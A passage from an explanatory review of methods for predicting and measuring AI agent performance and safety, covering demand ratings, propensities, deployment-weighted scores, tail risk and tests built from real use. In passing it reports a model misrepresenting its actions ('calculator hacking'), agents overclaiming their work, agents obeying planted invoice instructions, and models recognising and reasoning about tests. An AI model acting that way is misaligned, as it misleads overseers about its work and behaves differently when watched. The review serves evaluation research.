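In the version that *Nature* published, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the ratings to check whether benchmarks test what they are meant to test and nothing else. A benchmark passed if its items had a wide spread of levels on the abilities it was meant to test (a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and a mean below 2 on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks passed, and only five had the required spread on even one ability they were meant to test. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its items had the required spread only in the demand for finding details in the text. A civil service exam meant to test logic had a wide spread only in the applied and social science knowledge it required.

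The standard is harsh, since a benchmark made up entirely of very hard logic problems would fail because its problems vary too little in difficulty, even though it tests logic. But the ratings help explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, both of which are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5, while a typical GSM8K item requires level 2 and many OlymMATH Hard items require level 4 or 5.

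### Forecasts on unfamiliar tests

Zhou and colleagues compared their forecaster with two others that used the question's text. One was a small Llama model they trained to predict success, and the other used GloVe embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The table shows how well each forecaster separated successes from failures, using the discrimination measure that Rabanser and colleagues applied to agents' confidence. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

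| Forecaster | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six of the ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

*Averages over 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.*

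Forecasts based on the ratings were no better than the trained Llama's on familiar tasks, but they were better on unfamiliar ones. On new benchmarks, they differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for Llama's. A benchmark's average score can't show which items an agent is more likely to get right, because it gives the same forecast for every item.

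These first results come from models released by early 2025, and the advantage may be smaller for current ones. On new benchmarks, predictions from the ratings scored an average of 0.08 higher than Llama's for the nine models that answer directly, but only 0.02 higher for the six reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the ratings scored 0.71 and Llama 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, since o1 got 84% of the whole set right. Today's leading models would presumably find the set even easier, so the method needs harder items to be informative about them.

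Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language summary of the research, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The 88% figure appears to be a misreading of GPT-4o's discrimination score of 0.88, which does not measure accuracy and comes from familiar tasks. The score on new benchmarks was 0.83.

Even imperfect forecasts could help the firm decide which invoices to give to a clerk. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system that fails predictably can be easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably.

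### Whether the scales measure separate abilities

The ratings may be unreliable because a language model, GPT-4o, assigned them. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated samples of 50 items for each scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. But the index gives high scores to ratings that are close together, even if the raters put the items in a different order.

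Prunty and colleagues also tested whether two models put items in the same order. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated more than 19,000 items on a different set of 18 scales. On two scales, including one for attention, the models' ratings were almost unrelated, so the researchers dropped both scales. On the other 16, the rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. A single model's rating may therefore be only a rough guide to some demands.

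GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. Any tendency to give high ratings to tasks it did badly on probably explains little of this, because its results were also the easiest to predict for the two forecasters that didn't use its ratings.

A bigger problem is that the scales overlap. In Zhou and colleagues' data, ratings for abstraction correlated above 0.8 with those for two other scales, and leaving out 13 of the 19 ratings barely affected the forecasts on new benchmarks. Prunty and colleagues found so much overlap that they merged their 16 remaining scales into eight. The forecasts are therefore good evidence that the ratings capture what makes items hard, but much weaker evidence that each scale measures a separate ability. A few broad demands may account for most of the forecasts' accuracy, as one would expect if models differ mainly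 in a general factor.

Prunty and colleagues also used their eight scales to profile six systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and o4-mini. The profiles were similar. The systems were generally strongest in language, factual memory and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was far ahead of the others in planning. If most systems share the same weaknesses, a profile will be more useful for deciding which tasks to give an AI system than for choosing between systems.

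To match systems to jobs, the researchers asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work, then averaged each system's ability scores, weighted by the employees' answers. They recommend using the resulting suitability score to decide what to pilot. The score isn't a probability of success, and it doesn't show whether a system meets the minimum a task requires.

It is also unclear what the levels mean in human terms. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes replacing the one-in-ten rule of thumb with estimates of how many people in the world could solve each item. But those estimates also come from prompting a language model.

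### What a system tends to do

An agent that is able to do a task may still fail because of how it tends to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such tendencies, called propensities. In its model, more ability never makes success less likely, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In one example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but an overcautious system would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500. Similarly, an agent that handles invoices may pay a fraudster if it never asks the clerk for confirmation, but it saves the clerk no time if it asks about every invoice.

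For each item, a language model therefore rates an ideal band on a scale from −3 to +3. If the band runs from l to u and the system's propensity is θ, the chance of success is

A × 1/(1 + e^(−s(θ − l))) × 1/(1 + e^(−s(u − θ)))

Here s sets how steeply success falls outside the band, and A makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the band. With a band from −2 to 2 and the standard settings, a system at 0 always succeeds, one at 2 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one at 3 succeeds 17% of the time. Some tendencies need a limit on only one side. For example, obeying planted instructions is never useful, so a system can't do too little of it. Without the other limit, the formula becomes an ordinary ability curve.

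Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, answering beyond one's knowledge, and an artificial preference for red over blue. They wrote about 250 easy questions for each, so that wrong answers would reflect tendencies rather than a lack of ability. They then told 12 models to show each tendency to different degrees, and measured the level each model showed as the value of θ that best fitted its answers. For most models and propensities, the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9. This shows that the test detects tendencies a model has been told to adopt, which may be easier to detect than those it acquired in training.

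Adding propensity ratings improved the forecasts slightly. On six existing benchmarks, discrimination rose by only 0.0015 when the forecaster had trained on items from the same benchmarks, a gain that could easily be chance. On benchmarks it had not seen, discrimination rose by 0.019, and forecasts improved for 10 of the 12 models. The extra inputs were the items' ideal bands, not the models' measured propensities, so this is only indirect evidence that a tendency measured on one test carries over to another.

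None of the four propensities concerns deception or rule-breaking. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to 28 propensities, with rubrics and generated test items rated by a language model. It doesn't yet measure any AI system and acknowledges that there is no ground truth for the ideal bands. The rubrics' value will depend on whether they help researchers predict behaviour.

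### From single questions to agents

All these results come from single questions, mostly with one right answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their items resemble an agent's work. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leave agents to future research, although they expect propensities to matter more for agents.

Long tasks with tools are harder to rate than single questions. A rater can judge a question from its text, but what an agent has to do next depends on what it has already done. If it opens the wrong file, it may face a problem that nobody rated. Errors also accumulate, even if every step is easy. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from a mistake would complete a 50-step task only about 60% of the time. ADeLe's rating for length might capture some of this effect, but it does not measure how well an agent notices and corrects its own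 errors.

Another obstacle is that running an agent on 16,000 long tasks would probably cost too much. Fewer tasks may be enough, since Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same ability profiles from 6,179 of their items, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the demand ratings to choose smaller test sets.

Even with a good forecast of success, the firm would still need to test robustness, safety and the other trust properties separately. An invoice with a planted instruction may require no more planning or knowledge than an ordinary one, so both could get the same ratings on the 18 scales.

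## Testing agents on the situations they will meet

Even a good forecast for each kind of task doesn't show how often each kind will arrive. The firm's fifth premise, that the test tasks resemble the work, can fail in two ways. The tests may leave out situations that occur in the inbox, or include the right situations in the wrong proportions.

### How closely benchmarks resemble work

Agent benchmarks cover some kinds of work far more than others. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. The tasks clustered heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, made up 1.4% of the examples, and legal work, which is 70% digital, made up 0.3%. The researchers think this is because designers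 favour tasks that are easy to describe and to check automatically.

A firm that wants an agent for accounts work needs tests of accounts work, however few people do that work nationally. But public tests cover different kinds of work unevenly, so many buyers outside software will find few that are close to their own.

The people in a test may also behave differently from the people an agent will meet. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found that models with similar pass^5 scores on τ-bench's airline tasks differed markedly in how well they resisted customers who tried to talk them out of company policy. If real customers try this more often than the simulated ones do, two agents with similar scores will perform very differently.

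### Trustworthiness as an average over deployment

Qi and colleagues' second proposal is to define trustworthiness by the situations an agent will actually face. They call the frequencies of those situations the deployment distribution, and define an agent's trustworthiness as

T(a) = E[m(a, s)], with s drawn from the deployment distribution

Here a is the agent, s is a situation, and m(a, s) is the agent's set of scores on the five properties in that situation. E is the expected value, which averages each property's score over all situations and gives common ones more weight. A benchmark's designers choose its distribution of situations. If that distribution differs from the one in deployment, the benchmark average can be a poor estimate of the deployment average.

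Qi and colleagues estimate T(a) from a test set Q:

estimate = Σ w(s) m(a, s) / Σ w(s), summed over the situations in Q

The weight w(s) sets how much a situation counts. Weights proportional to real frequencies give the deployment average, while extra weight on dangerous situations gives a measure of risk. Weighting by frequency is right if the test set contains each kind of situation equally often. An evaluator who drew the test set from real work should weight every case equally, because common situations already appear more often in it.

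Suppose the firm sorts its inbox into routine, ambiguous and hostile tasks and tests two invented agents, G and H, on each.

| | Routine | Ambiguous | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| G breaks a rule | 0.1% | 5% | 40% |
| H breaks a rule | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of the inbox | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Severity of a broken rule | 1 | 5 | 100 |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind, G would break a rule in 15.0% of tasks and H in 4.2%. In the inbox, G breaks a rule in 0.23% of tasks and H in 0.54%, so the order reverses. H is much better on hostile tasks, but these are rare, and H is slightly worse on the routine tasks that make up nearly all the work.

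Weighting broken rules by severity reverses the order again. Over 10,000 tasks, G's broken rules add up to 457 severity points and H's to 168. Four failures on hostile tasks account for 400 of G's points.

The firm will not know these shares exactly, so it should check how much they matter. If the hostile share rose from 0.1% to about 1.1% and the routine share fell by the same amount, H would break fewer rules than G even without severity weights. With severity weights, H remains the better choice as long as at least about one task in 28,000 is hostile. A rough estimate of the hostile share is therefore enough to choose H, provided the firm agrees that a failure on a hostile task is far worse than one on a routine task.

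### Choosing the scenarios and correcting for the choice

To decide what goes into the test set, Qi and colleagues propose choosing the Q that maximises

α Cov(Q) + β Risk(Q) + η Comp(Q) − γ Red(Q)

Cov is how much of the range of situations the set covers, and Risk is how much it emphasises situations where failure would do serious harm. Comp is higher when scenarios combine several pressures, such as a planted instruction in an urgent invoice while the supplier database is down. Red is redundancy, which lowers the total when, for example, the set includes a tenth near-identical invoice. The Greek letters set how much each term counts. Evaluators would use deployment logs, incident reports, collections of known attacks and expert judgement to estimate how often each kind of situation arises and how much harm a failure would do.

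Qi and colleagues call this a design principle, not a fixed recipe. They don't give formulas for the four terms or values for the coefficients, so two evaluators could follow the principle and choose very different tests. For their own experiments, they wrote the scenarios themselves instead of drawing them from deployment data, and gave each one equal weight in the five scores. Nobody has yet compared scenarios chosen by this principle with scenarios chosen more simply, so it remains untested.

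A test set that favours dangerous situations also needs a correction before it can estimate an average. The usual method is stratified sampling, in which the evaluator divides the work into groups, tests each group separately, and weights the results by each group's real share of the work. A random sample of 3,000 tasks from the inbox would include only about three hostile ones, and G would have a 22% chance of completing all three without breaking a rule. The standard error of G's 457 severity points would be about 370, making the estimate nearly useless. With 1,000 tasks from each group, the standard error falls to about 20.

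Importance sampling applies the same correction to each case. The evaluator deliberately samples situations where failures are likely, then multiplies each result by the situation's real probability divided by its probability in the test. Hostile tasks make up 0.1% of the inbox and a third of the test, so each failure on one counts as 0.003 of a failure. Each failure on an ambiguous task counts as 0.057, and each failure on a routine task as 2.94. In 3,000 runs, G is expected to fail 400 hostile tasks, 50 ambiguous ones and one routine one. The weighted total is about 7, or 0.23% of 3,000, which matches the deployment average.

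### How much a clean record rules out

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. After n clean runs, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n. The firm would therefore need about 3,000 clean runs to show at this confidence level that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. If one run failed, the firm would need about 4,700 runs in all.

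A perfect score on a small test shows very little. Nine of the systems that Qi and colleagues tested passed all 14 scenarios for operational integrity, but an agent that fails 19% of the time has a one in 20 chance of doing the same. The runs also have to cover the situations the agent will meet. Running an agent 3,000 times on one invoice shows only how it handles that invoice.

Testing each situation once can miss failures too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave one response to each. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests.

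Importance sampling can find such failures with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues sampled responses from a deliberately less safe version of each model, then weighted each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which buyers of commercial agents rarely have.

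*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's responses. It finds rare behaviour in stages, each time keeping the prompts that produce the most severe responses and generating variations on them. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

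Another approach is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability p that each test query would produce a bad response. They fitted a straight line to the ten riskiest queries, relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of queries. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%, the line predicts about 5% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

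Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to estimate the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but too rough to certify that an agent meets a strict limit. The forecasts also depend on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the real ones.

### Losses that an average hides

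Rabanser and colleagues warn that averages hide rare disasters, and this is true even when the average is taken over the right distribution of situations. Suppose agent J loses $50 on 2% of payments and agent K loses $10,000 on one payment in 10,000. Both lose $1 per payment on average, but a single mistake by K could ruin a small firm.

| Loss per payment | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $1 | $1 |
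| 99th percentile | $50 | $0 |
| Average over the worst 1% | $50 | $100 |
| Average over the worst 0.1% | $50 | $1,000 |

The 99th percentile is the loss that 99% of payments do not exceed. It makes K look safer because it does not reflect how large the losses beyond that point are. The average loss over the worst cases, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, includes those losses and shows that K is more dangerous. The firm still has to decide what fraction of cases to count as the worst.

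Stochastic dominance avoids that decision by comparing the agents at every point. First-order dominance requires J to be no more likely than K to lose more than any given amount. J fails this condition because it is more likely than K to lose something. Second-order dominance requires J's average loss over the worst cases to be no higher than K's, whatever fraction of cases counts as the worst. J meets this condition, so any buyer who dislikes risk should prefer it.

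In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) ranked 12 language models this way on 5,000 instructions. They combined eight automatic measures into one score for each answer and compared the models' whole distributions of scores. Because strict dominance is hard to establish from a limited sample, they measured how close each model came to dominating the others. Flan-T5 came near the bottom of these rankings but sixth by average win rate, which measures how often a model beats its rivals but not how bad its worst answers are.

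The study shows that considering the worst answers can change a ranking, but it tested single answers from older models, not agents. The user also has to choose weights for the eight measures, so dominance does not remove the problem of combining different properties. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses the same idea in training, because limiting a model's expected harm does not limit its worst outcomes.

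All these measures depend on the firm having seen the rare losses. It would have to test K on about 30,000 payments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one $10,000 mistake. It might learn more by testing K on the kinds of invoice most likely to cause one.

### Tests built from real use

Several groups have built tests from records of real work, which should make the tasks more like those agents meet in deployment. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) recovered 5,291 tasks from employees' sessions with an agent at an AI start-up between March and May 2026, and kept 852 of them (16%). *RealClawBench* (2026) rebuilt tasks from developers' sessions, but only where the researchers could work out what the user wanted, reconstruct the files, check the result automatically and release the content safely.

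This filtering can make the test unrepresentative again. Ambiguous requests and confidential material are common in an accounts inbox, and they are the cases that filtering is most likely to remove. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, says more generally that the tasks they cover depend on where the data comes from and how the designers filter it.

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this by using scientists' opening requests to a commercial agent word for word, with their attachments and without a reference answer. They drew 200 sessions at random and ran nine models on them. They kept only the 178 that every model ran to completion, partly because some models refuse some requests. That makes the averages comparable, but it removes the requests that some models treat as unsafe and others don't. The researchers work for the company that sells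 the agent.

The scoring was also less certain because there was no reference answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score from three language-model judges, but two of the three ranked Claude Opus 5 first. The most common fault was claiming more than the work supported, which the judges flagged in 31.4% of their assessments.

The strongest evidence that realistic sampling helps comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A language model then counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used these counts as forecasts and compared them with the same counts from the new model's real conversations after release.

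The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It compared the simulation with a standard test made of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases, both methods applied and the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the standard test did so in seven.

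The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation's software and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked.

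Agents are hard to test realistically because their next step depends on what their tools return, and letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. Another model compared real and simulated runs and mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the session, code and records, the figure was 11.6%.

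Outside evaluators rarely have such records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, so public chat logs are a poor substitute for records of agents at work. The firm is better placed than most outsiders because it can test on its own past invoices.

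### Changing use, adaptive attackers and recognisable tests

One objection to this approach is that nobody knows in advance what mix of tasks an agent will meet, and the mix changes. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during a single model's time in use than between models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. If the firm keeps separate results for routine, ambiguous and hostile tasks, it can adjust the weight of each as the mix changes, without testing again. It needs new tests when a new kind of situation appears, for example when it gives the agent access to a second bank account. Some failures will still be unexpected. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some appear only in the full range of real use, and proposes finding them from how users respond.

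Attackers are a harder problem because they choose what to send, which makes past frequencies a poor guide. If the firm had no AI agent last year, that year's invoices will contain few instructions aimed at one. A fraudster who discovers that G gives in 40% of the time will also send more hostile invoices, so the hostile share depends partly on which agent the firm buys. It makes more sense to have skilled testers attack the agent, adapting as they go, and to set a limit on how often they succeed.

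Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own runs came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In tests of alignment, the model also reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

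Recognising a test does not prove that a model changed its behaviour. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took real targets for part of a simulation. The firm can make its tests harder to recognise by using real invoices and its usual file names. It can also supervise the agent for the first few weeks of work and compare how often the agent breaks rules with the rate predicted from the tests. If the difference is large, a clerk should keep checking the agent's work until the firm knows why.
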